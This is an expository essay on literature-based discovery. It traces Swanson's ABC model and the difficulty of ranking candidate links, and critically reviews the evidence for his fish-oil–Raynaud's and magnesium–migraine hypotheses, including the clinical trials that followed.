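# Literature-based discovery and what can be learned by reading alone

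## How a hypothesis is drawn from published papers

Literature-based discovery is a method of proposing new scientific hypotheses by combining statements from separate published papers, without new experiments. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, started the field in 1986. He compared two sets of medical papers and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. He worked mostly by hand, from titles. Other groups then wrote software to look for such connections, nearly all of it for biology and medicine. More recently, researchers have used large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can read papers and write out hypotheses.

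Literature-based discovery produces only a hypothesis. Looking back on their first ten years of work in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) wrote that they meant to draw attention to "an apparently unnoticed association that may be worth investigating", not to "prove" a link.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Literature-based discovery draws on what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge, meaning conclusions that published papers support or contain but that nobody is aware of. The term covers several situations. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues begin with the simplest, a paper that no living person has read, perhaps because it appeared in an obscure journal or was never indexed online. The paper contains the complete answer, and someone only has to find it. More often, the pieces of an argument are scattered over several papers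 and someone has to assemble them. Sometimes one group has published a hypothesis and another has tested it, but neither knows of the other.

In *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, Davies (1989) gave a longer list, which includes the undrawn conclusion from two or more premises, the combined weight of many weak and independent tests, and the hidden refutation. A hidden refutation is a published result that disproves or limits a hypothesis people still hold, so reading can rule out hypotheses as well as suggest them. Most work in the field has looked for undrawn conclusions. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019) reviewed 176 papers on the subject in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* and found that most of this literature relies on a single pattern of inference, the ABC model.

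Swanson and Smalheiser argue that specialisation leaves such gaps even when many scientists are reading. As a field grows, it splits into more specialties, so that each specialist still has a manageable number of papers to read. The number of possible connections between specialties then grows much faster than the number of specialties. Going from 100 specialties to 200, for example, raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900, and nobody has the job of looking for connections between them.

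Swanson's favourite precedent came eighty years before his own work. In the opening chapter of Bruza and Weeber's *Literature-based Discovery* (2008), he describes how Walter Sutton founded the study of chromosomes in heredity in 1903. Gregor Mendel had crossed peas and concluded that paired traits separate in the seed and pollen and recombine at random. Microscopists had independently seen paired chromosomes separate as germ cells form. Sutton, a microscopist himself, matched a pair of traits to a pair of chromosomes, which gave him a mechanism for Mendel's ratios. Swanson searched by hand for citations between the two fields in the preceding decades and found only a few isolated ones.

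Swanson also concluded from the story that a computer would have been of little use to Sutton once he had Mendel's paper, because seeing that the two halves fitted took inventiveness and a great deal of background knowledge. He therefore designed his software to put promising papers side by side for a person to think about. Swanson wrote this long before language models could read a paper and argue from it.

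### The ABC model

In the model, if some papers link A to B and others link B to C, but none link A to C, then A may be linked to C and someone should investigate. B is the linking term, the concept that appears in both sets of papers. In Swanson's usual example, A is a substance or some other outside factor, B is a change in the body, and C is a disease, though other writers use A for whatever they start from.

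The chain can have more than two links. In 1981, five years before Swanson's first paper on the subject, the biomedical researcher Gardner-Medwin noticed that a library computer would return many papers on neuroglia (the supporting cells of the brain) and potassium, many on potassium and spreading depression (a slow wave that silences the cortex as it passes), and many on spreading depression and migraine, but almost none on neuroglia and migraine. He argued for each link in depth in a paper that had collected about 100 citations by April 2007, most of them for its discussion of spreading depression. The paper prompted almost no work on the connection it suggested between neuroglia and migraine. When Swanson searched the medical index Medline for papers on both, he found six, three of which cited Gardner-Medwin.

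There are two ways of running the search. Open discovery starts from one concept, such as a disease, and looks for an unknown partner:

1. Collect the papers on the disease C.
2. List the words or index terms in them, and throw out those too general to mean anything, such as "treatment". The rest are possible linking terms.
3. Collect the papers on each linking term, and list the substances in those. These are the candidates for A.
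4. Strike out every substance that already appears together with C.
5. Rank what is left, and read the papers behind the top of the list.

In closed discovery, the user already suspects that A and C are related and wants to know what might connect them. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith for this. The 1996 version took the titles of all the papers on A and all the papers on C, listed every word common to both sets, and removed any of the roughly 5,000 words that its makers had marked as uninformative. For each remaining word, it showed the A and C titles containing it, so that the user could judge whether, say, "viscosity" meant the same thing in both sets. More recently, Smalheiser and colleagues suggest using a closed search to find possible reasons for a neural network's choice of drug when the physician cannot see why it was proposed.

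In *Literature-Related Discovery*, Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007) consider open discovery harder than closed discovery. They are surely right, because in closed discovery someone has already chosen the two topics to connect. Any two large sets of medical papers will share some words, so a list of linking terms is weak evidence that the pair was worth investigating.

Swanson preferred pairs of disjoint literatures, sets of papers that share no articles and do not cite each other. He also checked for co-citation, where a third paper cites both. If all of these links are absent, it is quite possible that nobody has ever considered the two sets together, but their absence is only a clue. The citation analysts Henry Small and Eugene Garfield commented on his work in a letter to the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science*. In his own letter to the editor, *Response* (1989),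 Swanson pointed out that after proposing a connection, one still has to find out whether it is already known.

### Too many candidates

Most of the difficulty is in step 5. Indexers at the US National Library of Medicine label papers with a fixed vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings. *Evolution of biomedical innovation quantified via billions of distinct article-level MeSH keyword combinations* (2022) covers 27,875 of these headings. A set of n terms has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which here comes to about 388 million. Any of the other terms could in principle link each pair, which makes about 10.8 trillion combinations of A, B and C.

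If a filter discarded 999 of every thousand pairs, about 388,000 would remain. A reader who spent ten minutes on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 32 years to get through them.

Some terms are easy to filter out. Arrowsmith removes uninformative words using a list that had reached roughly 9,500 entries by 2006. Many programs also keep only terms of a chosen type, so that a search for treatments returns drugs and foods but no surgical instruments or place names. The program then has to rank the remaining terms, and people have tried three main kinds of evidence for this.

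Co-occurrence is the oldest method. Two terms co-occur when they appear in the same title, abstract or list of index terms. Swanson and Smalheiser ranked each candidate A by the number of different linking terms (B) that joined it to C, presuming that more links meant a better chance that one of them mattered biologically. They also kept a linking term only if it was unusually common in titles about the disease compared with MEDLINE as a whole. A later program, BITOLA, used two similar measures. Confidence is the percentage of papers on C that also mention B, and support is the number of such papers.

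Ranking terms by a plain count of shared links favours those connected to many others. To correct for this, Jonathan Wren and colleagues estimated how many links two terms would share in a random network, and ranked pairs by how far the actual number exceeded that estimate.

Kostoff and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that if the best treatment for a disease with three main features were three vitamins, one for each feature, a ranking that favors single substances linked to all three would push every vitamin down. Their deeper objection is that if hundreds of papers connect a substance with a linking term, many researchers know about the connection, and one of them has probably already thought of linking the substance to the disease. High frequency would then be a sign of an old idea, and it would be better to look among the rare phrases.

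In a search on Raynaud's disease, researchers dropped the frequency rankings and inspected about 270,000 phrases by eye, which produced around 130 candidates. They did not systematically examine roughly 900,000 further phrases that occurred only once, although by their own argument these were the most promising. The candidates had passed a check for earlier mentions, but nobody had shown that they worked. We therefore learn more from the exercise about how much work it takes to do without a ranking than about whether rare phrases are better.

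Another weakness of co-occurrence is that it ignores how a sentence relates its terms, so "A raises B" and "A lowers B" count the same. Some programs therefore parse sentences and store the stated relation. Dimitar Hristovski and colleagues used such relations in two rules. Under the first, if patients with disease C have too much B and A lowers B, the program proposes A as a treatment; if they have too little, it looks for something that raises B. The other rule starts from a second disease that has the same change in B and an existing drug, and proposes that drug for C. Another system, Influence Search, gives a relation more weight when many documents mention it and takes into account how cautiously the researchers worded it.

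A language model can rank candidates from the text itself. Researchers give it one candidate at a time, with or without the abstracts behind it, and ask for a score, or they ask which of two candidates is better and combine many such comparisons into a ranking. The abstracts include details that a stored relation omits, such as the dose, the species and any doubts about the finding, and the model can use background knowledge that no one wrote into the filter. That background knowledge also makes the system harder to test, because the model's training text may have included the answer. This is one form of leakage, in which the answer or a strong hint of it reaches a system before the test. A high score from a language model is still a judgement based on reading and adds no new measurement.

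### Why the inference can fail

The ABC model resembles a syllogism, but Swanson warned readers not to be misled by the resemblance. If all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, then all whales breathe air, and no further evidence is needed. The ABC model links its terms by association, which doesn't guarantee a conclusion in this way, because A can be associated with B, and B with C, without A being associated with C.

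An inference can be wrong even when both premises are true and the effect is in the right direction. Aspirin lowers fever, and people with bacterial pneumonia have a fever, but aspirin does not cure bacterial pneumonia. The fever is a result of the infection, so lowering it does not remove the infection. An inference can also fail because the substance works only at a dose nobody could take, because one set of papers is about rats and the other about elderly patients, or because the effect on B, the linking factor, is real but too small to matter.

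The same is true of correlations. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, which is respectable for medicine, and B and C do too, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Two equal correlations must both be above about 0.71 to guarantee that A and C are positively correlated.

It helps to put probabilities on the steps. These too are invented. Say each of the two published links is true with probability 0.8, and that, if both are true, the effect of A carries through B to the disease with probability 0.25. If the three are independent, the hypothesis is true with probability

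0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.16,

or about one in six, leaving aside the chance that A helps by some other route. Better reading can raise the two 0.8s, by weeding out bad studies and misread sentences. If it made both links certain the result would still be only 0.25. The last factor depends on how the body works, and two papers that each stop at B may contain nothing about it.

A longer chain is less likely to hold. With three links and two places where the effect has to carry through, the same figures give 0.8³ × 0.25², or about 0.03. Three independent routes at 0.16 each do better, with a 41% chance that at least one holds. That is the best case for counting linking terms, but linking terms are seldom independent. Kostoff and colleagues examined the nine sets of papers through which a program called LitLinker had reached one of its proposals. Two of the sets, on neurotransmitters and on neuroprotective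 agents, had 1,493 articles in common, so a program that counts both sets counts those articles twice.

Nobody knows what share of such hypotheses is true. To estimate it, scientists would have to test a large number of them, including the dull and unlikely ones, but they mostly test the ones they already like.

### Surprise and truth

A system could easily raise its success rate by proposing obvious hypotheses. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps patients with COVID-19. The hypothesis that similar steroids also help is likely to be true, but a specialist could think of it without a computer. In the trade-off they describe, a hypothesis that departs further from current knowledge is more surprising but, other things being equal, less likely to be true.

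The trade-off between surprise and probability holds by definition if "surprising" means "improbable given everything known", but a hypothesis can also surprise someone who knows only part of the literature. A specialist who has read only the papers on the disease might give a hypothesis one chance in a hundred, while someone who has read both sets of papers gives it the 16 in a hundred of the example above. Literature-based discovery is useful when it finds proposals that look odd from inside either field but fairly reasonable to someone who knows both. Smalheiser and colleagues also point to old findings that researchers neglected, or seemed to refute with the methods of the time, and that look different beside newer work.

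The trade-off makes a success rate alone hard to interpret. Thilakaratne and colleagues note that most programs rank hypotheses by similarity, which favours those close to what is already known. A program that is right nine times in ten about close relatives of existing drugs may have contributed less than one that is right one time in ten about something no one would have tried. Smalheiser and colleagues would like programs to score how interesting a hypothesis is as well, but they know of no data from which a program could learn to do this.

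### New, correct, confirmed

Three questions apply to any hypothesis that comes from reading, and people run them together surprisingly often.

Swanson considered a hypothesis new if it had never appeared in the public record, even if every specialist privately took it for granted. An earlier paper or patent that states the hypothesis is called prior art, and it means the hypothesis is not new, even if the paper has been forgotten and the idea surprises specialists. Whether a hypothesis appears new therefore depends on how widely one searches. Swanson searched mainly in MEDLINE, while Kostoff and colleagues also want a patent search and an expert's opinion. It seems fair, as they argue, that someone who has searched only MEDLINE should claim only that MEDLINE contains no earlier mention.

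Is it correct? This is a question about the world, and its answer does not depend on who said what first.

How far has anyone confirmed it? Here the answer is a level, the strongest support the hypothesis has so far received. From weakest to strongest:

- Later mention in a paper. Other researchers write about A and C together after the prediction. Time-split tests, which give a system only papers from before a certain date and score it against later ones, usually count this as success. It shows that people took an interest in the link; the later paper may report that the treatment failed.
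- Computation. A simulation or a fresh analysis of existing data agrees with the hypothesis, for instance by predicting that a drug binds to a protein.
- Cell test. The effect appears in cells in a dish, where there is no liver to break the drug down and no patient to suffer side effects.
- Animal test. The effect appears in a living body, though not a human one, and often with an artificial version of the disease.
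- Controlled trial in patients. Researchers compare patients who get the treatment with similar patients who do not, ideally deciding by lot who gets which.

The levels measure support for a hypothesis, so a failed trial does not put it on the top level. A failed trial is evidence against the hypothesis, and it outweighs a good result in cells. The levels are different outside medicine. For a new material, the decisive step is to make a sample and measure it, and for a mathematical conjecture, it is a proof.

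The levels also differ in cost and time. A program can check thousands of predictions against later papers in an afternoon, while a trial takes years to test one.

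## Fish oil for Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disease, the hypothesis that started the field of literature-based discovery. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of the treatment in 1988. The trial supports a narrower claim than Swanson's hypothesis, although writers on literature-based discovery have called the hypothesis verified ever since. One critic also doubts that the idea was new in 1986.

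### Two sets of papers

During an attack of Raynaud's, blood flow to the fingers can stop. Doctors call the disease primary when it occurs on its own and secondary when it accompanies another illness, often scleroderma, which hardens the skin and damages small blood vessels.

Swanson made the medical argument in a biomedical journal in 1986. He described the papers behind it in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987). One set of 25 articles together argued that fish oil in the diet causes certain changes in the blood. Another set of 34 discussed how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. Those 34 were a small part of the medical literature on the disease. In *Using Latent Semantic Indexing for Literature Based Discovery* (1998), Gordon and Dumais counted 560 Medline records that mentioned Raynaud's from 1983 to 1985 alone.

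Swanson found virtually no citations between the two sets of articles, although there were 850 possible pairs with one article from each set. He also found no sign of a connection in co-citation, shared references or index terms.

The argument connected fish oil to Raynaud's disease through several linking terms. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery program, describes the link through the properties of blood. A few reports described Raynaud's patients with unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red cells. Other articles, whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. In *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*, Sang, Yang and colleagues (2015) list two more links, platelet aggregation (the clumping of the cell fragments that start a clot) and the contraction of blood vessels.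 Swanson discussed the second as vascular reactivity, meaning how readily a vessel tightens in response to a stimulus.

This looked promising because thinner blood with more flexible cells and fewer clumps should flow more easily through a narrowed artery, and an artery that is slower to tighten should narrow less. But thick blood might accompany the disease without causing it, as fever does in pneumonia, and a few reports of thick blood in patients are not enough to show whether it is a cause.

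### How Swanson came to the idea

Eugene Garfield, founder of the Science Citation Index, described Swanson's work as a planned search in Clarivate's *Linking literatures* (1994). In his account, Swanson set out to find a cure for Raynaud's and noticed that "blood" was an important subheading in the papers on it. He then looked for things that influence the blood changes seen in patients, and arrived at fish oil. Finally, he used the citation index to check that nobody had already made the connection.

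This account is probably too tidy, though it would make a model case of open discovery. Aamot reports in *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science* (2014) that Swanson and Smalheiser later explained that Swanson had come across both the fish-oil connection and the ABC pattern by accident. Jonathan Wren also remarks in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) that Swanson did not use open discovery here. Swanson wrote in 1987 of "trial-and-error" searching. These accounts are consistent if he noticed the connection by chance and then searched for relevant papers, but that is a guess.

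He also had a personal reason to be interested, because he had Raynaud's himself. The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* mentions this and argues that his method is best understood as a way of collecting evidence for a hunch he already had, which seems a fair description of this case. The origin of the hypothesis doesn't affect whether it is true, but it does make the case weak evidence that systematic searching works. When Wren ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by the number of links they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th, so a person working down the list would have had to consider about a thousand other candidates first.

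### The Albany trial

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published their full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In a double-blind trial, they randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo. The daily dose of fish oil contained 3.96 grams of eicosapentaenoic acid and 2.64 grams of docosahexaenoic acid, the two main omega-3 fatty acids in fish oil.

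The researchers examined the patients at the start and after 6, 12 and 17 weeks. All the patients took olive oil for the last five weeks so the researchers could see whether any benefit wore off. They measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers in room air and in water baths at 40, 25, 15 and 10 °C. They also used a stopwatch to time how long an attack took to begin, defining its start as the moment when blood flow and pressure in the finger disappeared.

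In the fish-oil group as a whole, the median time to an attack rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at six weeks (p = 0.04). Patients with primary Raynaud's gained the most. Eleven of those on fish oil had an attack in the first test, and the researchers could not induce one in five of them at the six- or twelve-week visit, compared with one of nine such patients on olive oil. In the coldest bath, finger blood pressure averaged 32 mm Hg higher in the primary patients on fish oil than in those on olive oil (p = 0.02).

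The researchers concluded that fish oil improves tolerance of cold and delays attacks in primary Raynaud's, but not in secondary Raynaud's.

The trial was properly designed but small. The researchers gave p = 0.05 for the comparison of five patients in eleven with one in nine, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for groups this small, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.16. If fish oil made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in six. The pressure result is stronger, but it comes from one of five temperatures at which the researchers took measurements, on several visits. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one of them will look good by luck.

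The disappointing result in secondary Raynaud's is also uncertain. At least 20 of the 32 patients had the primary form, which left at most 12 with the secondary form, divided between the two oils. With perhaps six patients in each group, a trial could easily miss a real benefit.

A cold-bath test in a laboratory also doesn't directly measure what patients care about, which is how often attacks come in daily life and how much they hurt. Fish oil has not become a standard treatment for Raynaud's. Doctors usually advise patients to keep warm, and if that is not enough they may prescribe a calcium-channel blocker such as nifedipine, which relaxes the blood vessels. Larger trials, with attacks counted at home, would be needed to show whether fish oil should also be a standard treatment.

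### What "verified" means here

In April 1988 the Albany researchers published a short conference abstract, and Swanson quoted its conclusion in a letter to the journal that had published his 1987 article. The quoted conclusion, that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure" and delay the onset of attacks, refers to Raynaud's patients in general, while the full paper restricts it to those with primary Raynaud's.

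The letter appeared as *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). Swanson was chiefly defending the claim that two sets of papers with no contact between them can be a source of new knowledge. A single good example is enough to support that claim, but a single small trial gives a doctor much less to go on when deciding what to recommend.

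Later descriptions were more confident. By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser thought the inference could count as a "successful prediction". Aamot writes that the hypothesis was "subsequently confirmed experimentally", and Sang and colleagues write that "medical experiments", in the plural, verified it two years later. None of them mentions that fish oil did not help patients with secondary Raynaud's.

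*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* includes a 1996 paper by Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay among the clinical trials that validated Swanson's hypotheses, but Gordon and Lindsay treated no patients. They repeated Swanson's literature search with the help of a computer. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes their work correctly but still credits them with "confirming the link" between Raynaud's and fish oil. A second search through much the same papers can confirm that they contain the argument, but it adds no evidence about how fish oil affects patients.

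The hypothesis has reached the highest level on the scale of confirmation, a controlled trial in patients, but with about as little evidence as a trial can provide. The trial also tested only the two ends of Swanson's chain, fish oil and Raynaud's disease. The reported benefits were in attacks and finger pressures, so even if fish oil does help, it may do so without thinning the blood.

### Whether Swanson prompted the trial

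Swanson probably did not prompt the Albany trial. The Albany researchers said they were interested in omega-3 fatty acids because taking them helps blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. That overlaps with Swanson's argument, but anyone already following research on fish oil would naturally have thought of it too. In his letter, Swanson reported the trial as news and took no credit for it.

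Swanson's later account with Smalheiser also suggests that the trial was independent of his work. When they listed their first seven hypotheses in 1996, they wrote that one of them, on the amino acid arginine, had led medical researchers to propose a clinical trial. They wrote of fish oil only that medical researchers had reported a trial two years after Swanson's analysis. They would surely have mentioned a connection if they had known of one. Bekhuis also writes that clinical researchers validated much of Swanson's work independently. Swanson's argument could have influenced the trial, since it was in print in 1986 and each patient spent only 17 weeks in the trial, but there is no positive evidence that it did.

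If the trial was independent, it is a better test of Swanson's prediction, because the researchers had no stake in his method. It is also less of an achievement for the method, because specialists had reached the same idea on their own and presumably would have run the trial even if he had never written about fish oil. He predicted the result from his reading, but there is no sign that his work brought it any sooner. Twenty years later, Kostoff (2008), in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?*, wrote that he knew of no major clinical trials of hypotheses from literature-based discovery.

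### Was it new?

Kostoff, who checked several of the field's claimed discoveries against earlier papers and patents, also doubts that the link between fish oil and Raynaud's was a discovery. He points out that researchers had been writing about fish oil and the circulation since at least the 1970s, including papers on atherosclerosis and thrombosis at the end of that decade and on peripheral vascular disease (disorders of the blood vessels outside the heart and brain) by the early 1980s. None of these papers mentioned Raynaud's. But most of the hospital websites that Kostoff looked at list Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease, and a 1998 Scottish guideline on drugs for peripheral vascular disease covers only Raynaud's and intermittent claudication, which is leg pain caused by narrowed arteries. He therefore questions how big a step it was from peripheral vascular disease to Raynaud's.

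His case would be even stronger with a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 1986, the same year as Swanson's paper. *In vivo indexes of platelet and vascular function during fish-oil administration* (Knapp, Reilly and colleagues, 1986) describes giving fish oil for a month to six patients with peripheral vascular disease and comparing them with seven healthy people. The journal was prominent, and the researchers were studying platelets and blood vessels, two of the links Swanson drew between fish oil and Raynaud's.

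Swanson never answered Kostoff directly in the published exchange, but his rule that only the public record counts, given in his chapter in the same Bruza and Weeber volume, could serve as a reply. The hypothesis was new by that rule, and Kostoff's own finding that none of the earlier papers named Raynaud's supports this. But the rule is too generous. It would also count as new the hypothesis that fish oil helps left-handed people with Raynaud's, which nobody would call a discovery even though it was unpublished.

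A better reply is that claudication usually comes from fatty deposits that permanently narrow the leg arteries, while Raynaud's comes from a temporary spasm. Diseases listed under the same heading in a guideline can still need different drugs. In the Albany results, taken at face value, the benefit did not even carry over from primary to secondary Raynaud's. Someone who knew that fish oil had been tried in patients with clogged leg arteries would have had a reason to try it for Raynaud's, but not much reason to expect it to work.

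Some of the papers on Kostoff's list are also weaker evidence of prior art than they look. One, from 1985, measured blood viscosity and the flexibility of red cells in healthy volunteers who took omega-3 fatty acids. Another, from 1979, examined how eicosapentaenoic acid keeps platelets from clumping. These papers connect fish oil to the linking terms, as the ABC model requires. If they counted as prior art, no hypothesis drawn from published papers could be new. The studies of patients with peripheral vascular disease are harder to dismiss, because the researchers had already given fish oil to people with a related illness.

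In a letter about Swanson's article, Small and Garfield (1989) suggested that a third group of papers, on various aspects of blood, might have linked the two sets through a longer path of citations. If so, the two sets were less isolated than they appeared from the lack of direct citations, and a specialist in blood flow might have known both.

Whether Swanson's hypothesis was new depends on how much of the literature one searches. A search for papers that mention both fish oil and Raynaud's finds none before Swanson's, so by that standard the hypothesis was new. A search of all of peripheral vascular disease finds earlier studies in patients, which makes his proposal an extension of a known idea to a neighbouring disease. In the literature on the circulation as a whole, it is one more suggested use for a substance that researchers had been recommending for years. Kostoff leaves the question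 open, but the proposal might fit his category of "innovation", an existing idea that nobody is pursuing fast enough.

The narrow search seems right for judging Swanson's claim, because a trial can test whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's, and the earlier papers had not addressed that question. But the idea followed fairly easily from those papers, and a group of specialists reached it within two years, apparently without his help.

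## Magnesium for migraine and the other early hypotheses

Swanson's second medical hypothesis, published in 1988, was that a shortage of magnesium may be one cause of migraine. Doctors have adopted it more widely than fish oil for Raynaud's disease, and some now suggest magnesium tablets to prevent attacks. But at least two physicians had already reported treating migraine with magnesium, and randomised trials of the tablets have had mixed results. Swanson and Smalheiser later published several more hypotheses, some proposing new links and others trying to explain or qualify links that researchers had already reported.

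### Eleven connections

As with Raynaud's, Swanson had a personal interest in migraine. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* mentions that he often had migraines. He again searched by trial and error, and he set out the result for information scientists in *A Second Example of Mutually Isolated Medical Literatures* (Swanson, 1989). He drew on 65 articles about migraine and 63 about magnesium, and no article in either set cited one in the other.

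Each of the eleven connections joins a statement from the migraine papers to one from the magnesium papers. The connection that has lasted best links the two through spreading depression, a slow wave in the cortex that Gardner-Medwin had written about. Some researchers suspected that this wave plays a part in the early phase of a migraine attack, and others had found that magnesium can inhibit it. A brain short of magnesium might therefore be more prone to the wave, and so to migraine.

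A 2025 review, *Magnesium and Migraine*, describes a possible mechanism. Magnesium blocks the NMDA receptor, a channel through which glutamate excites nerve cells, and this receptor has a large role in spreading depression and the transmission of pain. This mechanism is more detailed than the one Swanson proposed and is consistent with it. But spreading depression accounts for only some of the symptoms of migraine, according to a 2022 review, *Magnesium as an Important Factor in the Pathogenesis and Treatment of Migraine*.

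Calcium is another link between magnesium and migraine. Some drugs that keep calcium out of cells prevent migraine attacks, and magnesium also keeps calcium out of cells. Reasoning from this resemblance can go wrong, even among calcium blockers. Flunarizine prevents migraine, but nimodipine did no better than a placebo in European trials published in 1989.

The connection through epilepsy is even weaker. Some researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and others had reported an association between epilepsy and migraine. Even if both reports are right, the association could come from something unrelated to magnesium, such as a shared genetic risk.

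Several of the eleven connections overlap. Spreading depression and epilepsy, for example, both involve nerve cells that fire too easily. Magnesium also takes part in hundreds of chemical reactions in the body, so a patient reader could probably connect it to almost any common disease. Swanson was collecting connections in favour of the hypothesis, and a fair count would also include those against it.

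Swanson later returned to the example with Smalheiser and Torvik to see how well software could pick out the useful terms. In *Ranking Indirect Connections in Literature-Based Discovery* (2006), they found 1,410 words and phrases that titles on migraine shared with titles on magnesium. Only 43 of them, about 3%, belonged to the eleven arguments. They were surprised to find that pairs of unrelated sets of articles, matched in size to the migraine and magnesium sets, had about three times as many words in common. Most of the evidence in the magnesium case therefore comes from Swanson's reading of the papers behind those 43 terms.

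### Earlier reports of magnesium treatment

Swanson's sets of articles did not cite each other, but a few other papers had already connected magnesium with migraine directly. He discussed them in his 1988 article and again in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011). In 1967, K. H. Simon wrote that injections of magnesium glutamate had stopped migraine attacks, but gave the subject only six sentences in a book on the pharmacology of magnesium. In 1973, H. Vosgerau published an article in German on the same treatment, reporting that it had quickly ended attacks in ten patients. In 1985, B. M. Altura discussed what magnesium's blocking of calcium might mean for migraine, and A. C. Jain and colleagues measured magnesium in the blood and spinal fluid of patients.

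Swanson judged novelty by the public record, and by that standard the idea that magnesium helps with migraine was not new in 1988. Altura had already published the connection through calcium. Swanson collected eleven possible mechanisms, most of which nobody seems to have put together before, and placed more emphasis on deficiency as a cause. This was a real contribution, but a smaller one than discovering an unknown treatment.

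The earlier papers had attracted very little attention. In 1987, a Medline search for titles containing both "magnesium" and "migraine" still returned only Vosgerau's article, and a broader search that included index terms returned four records. Other researchers had cited Vosgerau only twice in fifteen years and had never cited Altura or Jain.

This changed quickly after Swanson's article. In the next ten years, about 57 articles cited Vosgerau, Altura or Jain, and all but two of them also cited Swanson. He took this as a sign that he had revived interest in the older work, which is probably the best explanation for the overlap. In the fish oil case, by contrast, the Albany researchers seem to have worked independently of him. The research on magnesium and migraine might still have happened without Swanson, because a researcher who was already interested could have found his article and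 taken the older references from it.

In the same paper, Swanson reported a small experiment. He combined 18 substances with 47 diseases, all chosen at random from the Medline vocabulary, and searched the literature from 1965 to 1987 for each of the 846 pairs. He found no articles for 789 of them. It is therefore normal for a substance and a disease to have no papers linking them, and only rarely a sign that everyone has missed something. Among the remaining pairs, Swanson looked for articles that hardly anyone had cited, hoping to find more cases like Vosgerau's, but Swanson's health failed before he could follow them up.

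### The trials of magnesium

Researchers soon found low magnesium in people with migraine. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989) reports that patients had lower levels during an attack than healthy people, based on magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which can estimate magnesium in the living brain. This alone could mean that the attack lowers magnesium, but a 2018 review, *The Role of Magnesium in Neurological Disorders*, also mentions studies that found low levels in blood, saliva and spinal fluid between attacks.

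In 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that more than twelve groups had reported either a magnesium deficiency in migraine or a good response to supplements. A count of favourable reports is a poor guide to whether a treatment works, because it leaves out the unfavourable ones. Two German groups published placebo-controlled trials in the journal *Cephalalgia* that year and reached opposite conclusions.

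Peikert and colleagues (1996) reported the favourable trial in *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium*. The 81 patients were aged 18 to 65 and had an average of 3.6 attacks a month. After four weeks in which their attacks were recorded without treatment, they took either 600 mg of magnesium a day, as a citrate salt, or a placebo for twelve weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. In the last four weeks, attacks were 41.6% less frequent than before treatment in the magnesium group and 15.8% less frequent in the placebo group (p < 0.05). For a patient with 3.6 attacks a month, this would mean about 1.5 fewer attacks on magnesium and 0.6 fewer on placebo, so the magnesium would prevent a little under one attack a month.

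Volker Pfaffenrath and colleagues gave 69 patients either a placebo or a slightly lower dose of magnesium (about 490 mg a day, in a different salt), also for twelve weeks. They counted a patient as a responder if the duration or intensity of the migraines fell by at least half. Ten of the 35 patients on magnesium responded, as did 10 of the 34 on placebo. The researchers had planned for 150 patients but stopped after an interim analysis showed no difference between the groups. Nearly half of the magnesium group reported side effects, mostly soft stools and diarrhoea, compared with about a quarter of the placebo group.

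The two results conflict less than they seem to. Peikert and colleagues mainly measured how often attacks came, and they also found no significant difference in how long or how severe the attacks were. The Pfaffenrath trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. With 10 responders in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 22 percentage points in favour of placebo to about 21 in favour of magnesium. But Pfaffenrath and colleagues saw no benefit in the number of attacks either, so the choice of outcome can't explain the whole disagreement.

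Specialists who favour magnesium have suggested that trials of tablets gave weaker results than infusions because many people absorb magnesium poorly by mouth. The New York Headache Center's *Magnesium and migraines* (2015) recommends that every migraine sufferer try magnesium. It reports that about half of patients have a deficiency during an attack and that those patients improved dramatically after an infusion into a vein. Poor absorption is a plausible explanation, and the diarrhoea in the Pfaffenrath trial fits it, but someone could explain away almost any failed tablet trial this way. A proper test would select patients with low magnesium, confirm that the tablets raised it, and see whether those patients did better than similar ones on placebo.

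Infusions have not given consistent results either. In 2005, Yildiray Cete and colleagues treated 113 patients with migraine in an emergency department. They gave each patient a drip containing an anti-nausea drug, salt water or 2 grams of magnesium, and pain fell by about the same amount in all three groups. This trial tested Simon and Vosgerau's claim more directly, since both had been trying to stop attacks rather than prevent them. Vosgerau had no comparison group, and migraine attacks eventually end on their own.

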